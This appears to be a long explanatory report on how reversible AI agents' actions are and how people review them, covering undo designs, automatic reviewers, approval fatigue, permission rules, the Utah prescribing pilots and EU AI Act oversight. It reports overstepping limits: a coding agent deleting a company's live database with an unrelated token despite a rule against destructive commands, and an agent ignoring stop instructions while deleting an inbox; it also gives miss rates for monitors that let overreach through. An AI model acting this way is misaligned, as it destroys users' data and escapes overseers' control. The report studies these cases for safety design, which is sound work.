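where E stands for the expected value and "keep" and "delete" are next month's gains. The first term is what the shop expects if it learns the facts and then picks the better choice, which is $900 here. The second is what it expects if it must choose without learning anything. Deleting would then lose $500 on average, so it would keep the copy and gain nothing. The option value is therefore $900. It can never be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it.

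OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead measures the gain from waiting relative to the best choice available now. That choice is to delete now, which is worth $500, so the gain is $400. A quoted option value is ambiguous unless its definition is given.

The argument doesn't justify waiting in every case. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that an investor should commit when waiting costs more than the expected value of the information gained. The shop's information is worth $1,400, because in one case in ten it prevents a $15,000 loss but adds $1,000 in storage costs. The shop should delete the copy now if storage for this month alone would cost $2,000, or if it would learn nothing by waiting.

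*Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. But sometimes people learn only by acting. For example, withdrawing a release and seeing whether payments recover may be the quickest way to find out whether the release caused the problem.

Option value may also matter less in practice than estimating ordinary costs accurately. The OECD chapter describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but conventional questions about the forest's value mattered considerably more.

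### When delay is the irreversible choice

Delay can also do permanent damage, and the OECD chapter gives climate policy as an example. Money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover, which favours waiting for better science, but the warming during the wait may also be impossible to reverse. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a blog post on such decisions, adds that delay often gradually reduces the benefits of acting and sometimes means missing the opportunity.

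A shop that withdraws a release as faulty can put it back later, but it can't recover the sales it loses by waiting to withdraw it. Hutchins argued that the same is true of a suspected network intrusion. A rule of "when in doubt, do nothing" would be wrong in both cases, because doing nothing closes off more options than acting.

### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting an agent's actions into five classes. The table gives an example of each from the shop.

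| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act alone | Reading the payment log |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Ordering stock that the supplier takes back for a fixed fee |
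| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an unknown amount of work | Ask each time | Cancelling an engineer's access to the servers |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing is enough | Never act alone | Sending the customer list to another company |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The agent must already be able to restore that state without anyone's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or used the changed state. A log of every price the shop has charged meets the first condition, but the agent may not have permission to change prices back, and customers may already have bought at the wrong prices.

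The class depends on the circumstances as well as the command. If saving the copy fails, editing the settings file is no longer R1. If an action has several effects, the worst one determines its class. The system puts any tool it doesn't recognise in R4. The classes don't account for tool malfunctions.

Withdrawing a sound release probably belongs in R2. The agent can restore the release, but customers will have noticed the change, and the shop loses a predictable $3,000. The suggested policy for R2 is to ask or to use a budget, but the classes ignore the cost of delay. Asking would cost the shop far more than it saves, so a budget works better. The shop could let the agent act alone until its wrong withdrawals had cost $15,000 in a month, then require approval.

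### How far people agree on the classes

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft classes for 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 333 of the tools (62%) in R0 and 115 (21%) in R4, leaving only 88 in the three classes between. These are shares of the available tools, so they are weak evidence of how often agents use each one.

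Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings, or 50.7%, matched the registry. Of the rest, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

The overall figure is hard to interpret because the sample deliberately included every tool in the rare R1 and R2 classes. If the match rate for each class held across the whole registry, about 74% of the ratings would match. The disagreement was greatest for the tools that the registry called restorable, which matter most for letting an agent act. Sufi agreed on one of these 31 tools and put 15 in R2, 10 in R3 and 5 in R4. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

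This was also a weak test of agreement. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had suggested them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't treat 50.7% as a measure of accuracy and call for a study with several independent reviewers. Until such a study is done, an organisation should test any claim that an action is restorable before relying on it.

The tools' own descriptions cannot replace the registry. Under the protocol, a tool's maker can mark it as read-only or destructive, but cannot mark an action as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into classes for 481 tools, and the classes differed from the registry's for 118 of them. In 20 cases, the marks would have let an agent act where the registry required approval.

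Labels can also affect how safe people feel. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary chat interface with one that, among other features, marked actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. The 37 participants felt more able to recover from mistakes with the second interface, even though the agent's actions had the same results in both. A wrong label might therefore give people false confidence.

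### Undoing the agent's work without undoing anyone else's

Restoring the earlier state can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent editing a text file, sometimes followed by a colleague's edit. They then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit, using four versions of the file.

| Method | No later edit | Colleague changed another paragraph | Colleague changed the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
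| Restore the saved copy | Worked | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Worked | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |
| Remove only the agent's edit | Worked | Worked and kept the colleague's edit | Left the file alone |

All four versions of the file gave the same results. When a method left the file alone, it preserved both the colleague's work and the agent's mistake, which a person would have to correct.

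The same thing happened in a database, where the agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table. A check that compared the database with its original state would have found nothing wrong, although the colleague's row was gone. In Git, a program that tracks versions of code, a command to remove the latest change removed a colleague's change and left the agent's in place.

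Whether an action can be undone can depend on the program. When the researchers closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. With a more elaborate text editor, they lost the text in all three browsers.

These tests show that undoing can fail, but not how often, because Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims. The files were small and artificial, and the colleague always finished editing before the undo began. In a busy shop, customers may place orders while the agent is restoring the database, and that is probably harder to handle. Waghmare and Sufi also say they haven't shown that using the classes reduces harm in practice.

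### Making actions easier to undo

An organisation can often change how reversible an action is by changing the tool. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that using a more capable model doesn't have this effect, since it still can't unsend an email. They recommend making tools' actions reversible by default, adding ways to compensate, and leaving irreversible steps until later.

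The simplest change is to replace deletion with a move to a trash folder that empties after a set time. This helps only if someone notices the mistake before the folder empties, so a 48-hour limit may be too short for a long weekend. Meanwhile, the shop keeps paying for storage and holding data that a customer may have asked it to erase. If the shop could instead move the old payment records to an archive for $100 this month, it would save $900 now and $900 on average next month. That total of $1,800 is twice the expected gain from waiting.

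A snapshot is a copy of the whole state that the agent saves before changing it. In the earlier example, an unnecessary restore of the payment database cost $500,000, so the agent had to ask first, at an expected cost of $24,450. Suppose that the agent first takes a snapshot, which delays the repair by 2 minutes, and that reversing a wrong restore then costs $20,000, including the work of merging in the orders placed since. Acting without asking now costs:

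0.9 × $3,000 + 0.1 × $20,000 = $4,700.

The snapshot makes the agent's mistakes cheap enough, though no less frequent, that the shop no longer needs to wait for an engineer. This saves nearly $20,000 per alert.

If an agent's emails wait in an outbox for ten minutes before being sent, anyone who spots a mistake in that time can cancel them. This adds ten minutes to the decision latency, which is harmless for a newsletter but not for a warning that someone else is using a customer's card.

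### Compensating for a sequence of steps

When an action has several steps, a failure halfway through can leave it partly done. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses this problem in databases. A long transaction can keep others from using the data they need, so the paper proposes dividing it into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a *saga*. Either every step succeeds, or the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already completed.

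At the shop, a saga for an order might reserve the item, charge the customer's card and book a courier. If no courier is available, the system refunds the card and then releases the item. This doesn't restore the earlier state exactly. The customer may see both the charge and the refund, and another customer may have gone elsewhere because the item seemed to be out of stock. The shop accepts these effects so that other transactions can proceed in the meantime.

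Sagas also help when a user changes their mind. Zhai and colleagues tested agents on simulated tasks, such as planning a trip, and changed the instructions partway through. One method found the earliest step that conflicted with the new instructions, undid or compensated for everything from that step on, and continued. It worked about as well as starting over, but discarded only about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

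### An agent whose job is to undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built STRATUS, a system of AI agents that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to fix it, and a fourth, the undo agent, reverses attempts that make things worse.

Each repair attempt follows the same procedure:

1. The system records the current state and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines.
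2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. The system calculates the score again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the score is higher or the service has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

The system rejects any command it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can undo. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

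On two sets of test faults, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents. Its designers credit much of this to the undo agent, which let the system try a repair, reverse it and try another. The tests used models such as GPT-4o, which are now well out of date, but newer models also make mistakes that someone has to reverse.

The designers prove that severity never ends up higher than it started. The proof assumes that every undo works perfectly, which they admit is difficult when an action affects other systems. It also doesn't cover severity during an attempt. In one of their examples, severity rises from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. At the shop, customers would be unable to pay during that time, and the undo agent couldn't recover the lost orders.

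There is also little evidence from real services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, found that evidence for undo and similar safeguards in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

Another approach is to check whether an action can be undone before taking it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check that searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one, and blocks the action if it finds none good enough. In tests with six models on simulated customer service in three industries, scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry. The strongest model did worse in all three industries, and its airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so the check may still have been worthwhile. But blocking everything that is hard to undo probably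 also blocks useful work, since customers often want a permanent result, such as a cancelled order.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's main database. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described the incident in a post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

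The agent was doing a routine task on a test copy of the software when a login failed. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it gave access to the whole account. The agent then sent a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups in the same volume.

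This was *overreach*, meaning that the agent did something its user hadn't authorised. Its instructions included a rule against destructive commands. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. That is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

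Railway already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, which Abdelwahab, who works there, had announced as protection against accidents. But this applied only to deletions made on Railway's website. The agent used the API, the interface for programs, which deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* says that Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too.

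By Waghmare and Sufi's standards, the deletion was R3 at best. Railway kept separate backups in case of disaster, so a saved copy existed, but neither the agent nor Crane could write it back. A proper undo path would have required:

- a delay before permanent deletion, whichever interface the command came through
- backups in a separate place, which the same token couldn't delete
- a way for PocketOS to restore the data without waiting for Railway

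Someone would also have had to notice in time. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been more than enough time, and the outage might have lasted minutes instead of days.

Crane and Abdelwahab each have a reason to blame someone else, but they agree about the command and the missing undo. They disagree about tokens. Crane says Railway's tokens give unlimited access, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the website didn't make the choice clear. Railway does offer tokens limited to one project or environment, and one that worked only on the test copy would have prevented the deletion. Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete alone. That would help too, but every deletion would have to wait for a person, whereas an undo period lets the agent carry on.

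### How reversible steps can add up to an irreversible result

Checking each action separately isn't enough, because one step can remove the means of undoing another. Suppose the shop's agent runs short of storage. It moves old order files to the trash, then shortens the time before the trash empties from 30 days to one hour. Each step is reversible on its own, but together they permanently delete the files after an hour.

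Harmless steps can also combine to disclose information. Reading a customer's record and opening a web page change nothing, but if the agent puts the customer's details into the page's address, whoever runs the website receives them. Once the agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

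They applied this rule to recordings of agents that attackers had tried to manipulate. In 29 of the successful attacks, they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that required approval only for changes would have caught 18. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the simpler rule produced 1,895 approval requests and the stricter rule only 9 more. The 11 extra catches all depended on treating web pages as a way data could escape. All the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

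Long chains are also harder to undo because the undo can fail at any step. If each undo works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of undoing every step is 82% for 20 steps and 61% for 50. POLAR scores a sequence by its weakest step, so 50 such steps would score the same as one. That is reasonable for spotting a single irreversible step, but it understates the risk of a long sequence. STRATUS's limit of 20 commands reduces this risk, and limits on how fast an agent may act can also help.

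When people undo an agent's action, they can easily overlook what the agent has stored in its memory. Suppose an agent withdraws a sound release and notes that the release is faulty. An engineer restores the release but doesn't correct the note, so the agent withdraws it again the next day. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, found that researchers had paid more attention to storing and retrieving that information than to recovering from errors in it.

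When a task has to include an irreversible step, it usually makes sense to do that step last. If the shop's agent has to correct 500 invoices and email them to customers, it should prepare and check all 500 before sending any. The work done before sending is easy to undo, and an engineer who reviews the batch before it goes out can still keep any mistakes from reaching customers.

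## Choosing when people review the agent's actions

So far, engineers at the shop have reviewed proposals before the agent acts on them. People can also review an action while a countdown runs, while the agent is working, or after it has finished. A later review delays the action less but can stop fewer mistakes.

| Form of review | Delay it adds | Mistakes it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before every action | However long a person takes to answer | Any mistake the reviewer recognises |
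| Veto period | A fixed time | Any mistake someone recognises before the time runs out |
| Live supervision with the power to interrupt | None | The rest of a mistake that is still under way |
| Checks afterwards | None | Repeats of a mistake, and the original if someone can undo it |

### When there is no time for approval

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes testing whether people can approve each action by comparing the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If the time available is shorter, the organisation must either let the system act within limits that a named person has set in advance, or not automate the action.

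Urgency alone doesn't justify letting a system act. In Ghanem's scheme, a system may block a suspicious source of traffic without asking first, as long as the block expires automatically. The system cannot take an action outside the agreed limits, even if the action is urgent.

The test is easy to apply when there is a deadline, such as a delivery van leaving in 20 minutes. A faulty release has no deadline, so the shop has to choose one. If it will accept a loss of $10,000, the withdrawal must take effect within 10 minutes, which leaves 9 for the review after the agent's own minute. The review time has to include the wait before anyone starts. An engineer opens the proposal after 10 minutes and needs 5 more to read it and decide, so the review takes 15 minutes and misses the deadline, even though reading and deciding alone would fit. A long review queue would add to the wait.

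The word "competent" matters too. Anyone can click "approve" within ten seconds, but this only makes the decision look reviewed.

### When silence counts as consent

A veto period limits the wait, but it stops mistakes only if it is long enough for someone to notice the announcement and make a decision. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that engineers notice nine proposals in ten after 2 minutes and the tenth after 82, and then need another 5 minutes to decide. A 7-minute veto period gives them time to review nine in ten. A 5-minute period would delay the agent without giving them time to stop any of its actions.

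The 7-minute veto period suits the database restore, where a mistake costs $500,000. Requiring approval has an expected cost of $24,450. The veto period lowers this to $21,250 because the shop avoids the occasional 82-minute wait, even though engineers stop 72% of wrong restores instead of 80%. If a mistake cost more than $900,000, approval would be cheaper, because the additional wrong restores would cost more than the avoided waits save. For withdrawing a release, the veto period costs about $7,300 per alert, compared with $1,200 for letting the agent act at once.

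### Watching the agent work

Live supervision adds no delay, but it helps only if the action takes long enough for someone to interrupt it. The command that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A person has a much better chance of stopping a 20-step repair after the third step goes wrong.

The interruption also has to stop the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and didn't stop when told to. A supervisor therefore needs a way to cut off the agent's access that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

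Watching is also expensive. If five minutes of an engineer's attention costs $50, an eight-hour shift costs $4,800, more than a wrong withdrawal would cost. People are also bad at watching a system that is usually right. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both experts and novices become complacent and that training doesn't reliably prevent this. Live supervision makes more sense when someone is already working alongside a coding agent than when an agent might act once a week, at night.

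### Checking a sample afterwards

Ghanem argues that when an agent takes many actions, people find more mistakes by carefully checking a sample than by approving every action, because people who approve everything stop paying attention. Ghanem has not tested this hypothesis, and whether it is true depends on how people choose the sample.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and an engineer has 200 minutes to review them. The engineer can spend one minute on each action before approving it, or five minutes checking each of 40 actions afterward. If a five-minute check catches 80% of mistakes, checking 40 actions at random catches 16% of the day's mistakes on average, so the one-minute reviews are better if they catch more than that. But if the engineer can pick out 40 risky actions that include half of the mistakes, the five-minute checks catch 40%. Those checks happen after the actions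 have taken effect, so they suit actions that someone can undo.

### What users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a large study of how people review agents' work. Part of it covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can choose to have all actions approved automatically instead. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 used it in over 40%.

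More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the agent's work between one stop and the next. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt.

However, the figures don't show that the newer style is as safe. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and the second most common was that the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Nobody knows how many mistakes the users missed. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, and they may give it harder tasks.

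The study also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled a person as involved when no one was. Anthropic suggests that involvement falls on complex tasks because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

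Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi classed 21% of the tools they studied as irreversible. Agents may rarely use those tools, or the two studies may define "irreversible" differently. The 0.8% is also a share of actions, and a task can include many. If irreversible actions were spread randomly, 55% of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one, but they probably cluster in certain kinds of work.

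Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action an agent takes. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in this advice, but its data support the advice. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, this rule would make people approve about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* means people pay less attention to approval requests as they receive more of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as a problem with manual approval and reports that users accept 93% of them.

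That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. At the shop, 90 of every 100 proposals are right. An engineer who accepts all 90 and catches eight of the ten wrong ones accepts 92%. A bored engineer who rejects eight proposals at random also accepts 92%, but catches on average only 8% of the wrong ones.

To tell these two engineers apart, the shop needs to know which proposals were wrong. It could occasionally insert a proposal that it knows to be wrong, making sure that nothing happens if the engineer approves it. Ghanem recommends such tests, and also having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. The shop would need many test cases, because if an engineer caught 16 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

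The obvious remedy for fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the safest, and a person reviews the rest. This can improve protection even though people review fewer actions. Suppose an engineer gets 100 requests a day, of which only 10 could do real harm, and catches 40% of mistakes. If reviewing only those 10 raises the catch rate to 80%, the engineer catches twice as many harmful mistakes.

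### An automatic reviewer

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most approval prompts with a second AI model that reviews riskier actions, such as running commands. The agent can read files and edit those in the current project without review. The second model first applies a quick filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again at greater length.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
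|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in Anthropic employees' own work, and the second from 52 real cases of overreach. The second step spares users about 810 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions, but it more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" code doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

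Whether missing 17% is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic considers it a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and hands control to the user.

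This greatly reduces interruptions. Cursor has a similar reviewer, which blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and only about 7% of chats in that mode have any interruptions. These figures measure convenience, though, and don't show how many harmful actions get through.

An automatic reviewer's main advantage for an urgent decision is speed. Suppose one could check the shop's database restores in 10 seconds with the same error rates, 0.4% and 17%, and that its refusals were final. The expected cost would be about $9,800 per alert, compared with $24,450 for an engineer's approval. The automatic reviewer would stay cheaper than the engineer as long as it caught more than about 54% of wrong restores.

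It may not do so well here, for two reasons. Anthropic's reviewer mainly judges whether the user authorised an action, while the shop needs to know whether the agent's diagnosis is right. The reviewer and the agent may also make the same mistakes if they are similar models. Ghanem suggests measuring this by dividing the rate at which a reviewer misses the agent's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors from elsewhere. If it misses 34% of the agent's errors and 17% of the others, the ratio is 2, and testing it only on planted errors would make it look better than it is.

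The automatic reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. Monitoring a model's reasoning is a separate safeguard, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Rules that users write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to have people set rules beforehand. Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering emails and booking a trip to the airport. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

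One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant for review. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | A model screened actions first | Wrote their own rules |
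|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, mostly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Choosing "never" for private information would have stopped two overreaching actions without blocking anything necessary, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. All three groups felt about equally in control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor test of a permission system.

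The results also suggest that the shop's assumed catch rate of 80% may be too high. Even the most successful group, which spent about eight seconds on each decision, caught only 60%. At that rate, asking about a database restore would cost $34,450 instead of $24,450, though acting without asking would still cost more.

Mistakes had no consequences in this simulation, so participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own money. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. In the group asked to review every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. Even excluding that action, the people who wrote rules approved 61% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 32% in the group that reviewed every action. The experiment can't show what caused this gap. Yan recruited more than half of the rule-writing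 group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without these later recruits.

Yan suggests replacing some prompts for reversible actions with a veto period, a short countdown during which the user could cancel. The experiment didn't test this, and its benefit would depend on how often people were watching when the countdown began.

### Loosening review in stages

An organisation can also start with strict review and relax it as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments that patients apply to the skin. According to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, it handles only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the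 company's plan:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | Not stated |

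To reach the next stage, the system must agree with the physicians in 95% of cases and cause no serious harm, and the state must consent in writing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for twelve months. It bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service and specifies that the state does not endorse the product.

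These conditions would detect common problems but not rare ones. If none of the first 100 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as 0.6%. Physicians can also agree with the system when it is wrong, particularly if they see its choice before making their own. In the third stage, if a software update caused 20 wrong prescriptions in a month, the sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one. With five wrong prescriptions, the chance would be 41%. Checking every reported side effect should help, because it directs physicians to the cases most likely to matter.

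Acne is a sensible place to start loosening the review, since patients can usually stop a treatment that doesn't suit them. Looser review would mostly save physicians' time. Reducing delay matters less, because a few more days of mild acne do little harm.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions, was more controversial. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* explains that physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone in that class. This is a good rule because the system's record with one class of drug is weak evidence of how it will perform with another. Utah's medical licensing board still urged the state in April 2026 to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state's reply, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP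 Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that complex cases go to a physician and that patients can ask for one.

The shop could copy these stages for some of its agent's actions, but doing so for withdrawals would be expensive. Requiring approval costs $13,310 more per alert than letting the agent act, so requiring it for the first 100 alerts would add about $1.3 million. Testing the agent on recordings of past incidents would give much of the same evidence for far less.

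### The case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause. In remarks reported in *Green* (Hindi, 2025), Green added that overseers often have many cases and little time.

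Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan.

Ghanem accepts that people are unreliable reviewers but argues that better conditions can make them useful. Reviewers should be able to do the task themselves, have enough time and information, practise regularly and have the power to stop the system. Ghanem thinks review without these conditions shouldn't count as oversight. Yan's experiment also suggests that human review can help, since people who had to approve each action stopped 60% of the overreach.

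These replies don't fully answer Green. Letting through 40% of overreach may be unacceptable, and better conditions don't prevent an organisation from blaming its reviewer when something goes wrong. But a public review before adoption can't stop an individual mistake months later, so Green's proposal may work better alongside reviews of individual actions than in place of them. Green and Ghanem both imply that an organisation should measure how well its reviewers perform before relying on them.

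### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

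Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so a veto period or live supervision might be enough in some cases. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

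The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and on 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, so a company should check the current text for its system's date.

An agent that withdraws faulty releases from an online shop is probably not high-risk under the Act, but an AI system that decides which of the shop's customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments probably is.

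## Testing whether an agent asks when it should

People can review an action beforehand only if it reaches them. Software can guarantee this for some actions by refusing to carry them out without approval. For the rest, the agent usually decides when to ask. A *missed question* occurs when it acts but should have asked, and a *needless question* occurs when it asks but should have acted. At the shop, a missed question about restoring the payment database costs $26,450 on average, which is the difference between the cost of acting and the cost of asking. A needless question about withdrawing a release costs $13,310.

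### Judging a proposed action

The simplest test is to describe an action to a model and ask whether to go ahead. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios of this kind about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each gives a user's instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Ten models judged every scenario five times, and three computer science students labelled the same scenarios for comparison.

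The models were much better at noticing missing facts than at judging when they needed permission. In twelve scenarios the user left out something necessary, such as which of two files with the same name to move, and every model asked for it every time.

To find out which features affected the models' decisions, Pochampally included 48 matched pairs of cases, each pair designed to differ in a single feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes moving a thumbnail to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, in the first case and deleting it permanently in the second. A model that takes reversibility into account should be less likely to act in the second case.

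| What changes within the pair | Fall in the rate of acting, lowest and highest of ten models |
|---|---|
| The user asked for something narrower | 78.3 to 100 points |
| The action can't be undone | 16.7 to 63.3 points |
| A mistake would cost more | 0 to 65.0 points |
| Other people will see the result | −1.7 to 16.7 points |

All ten models became more cautious when an action was irreversible, but by very different amounts. These figures are rough because each feature has only 12 pairs, and 13 of the 24 pairs about reversibility and cost also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without the flawed pairs, the response of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to higher costs fell from 41.7 points to 12.0, while that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 65 to 100. A few badly written pairs can therefore change which model looks more careful.

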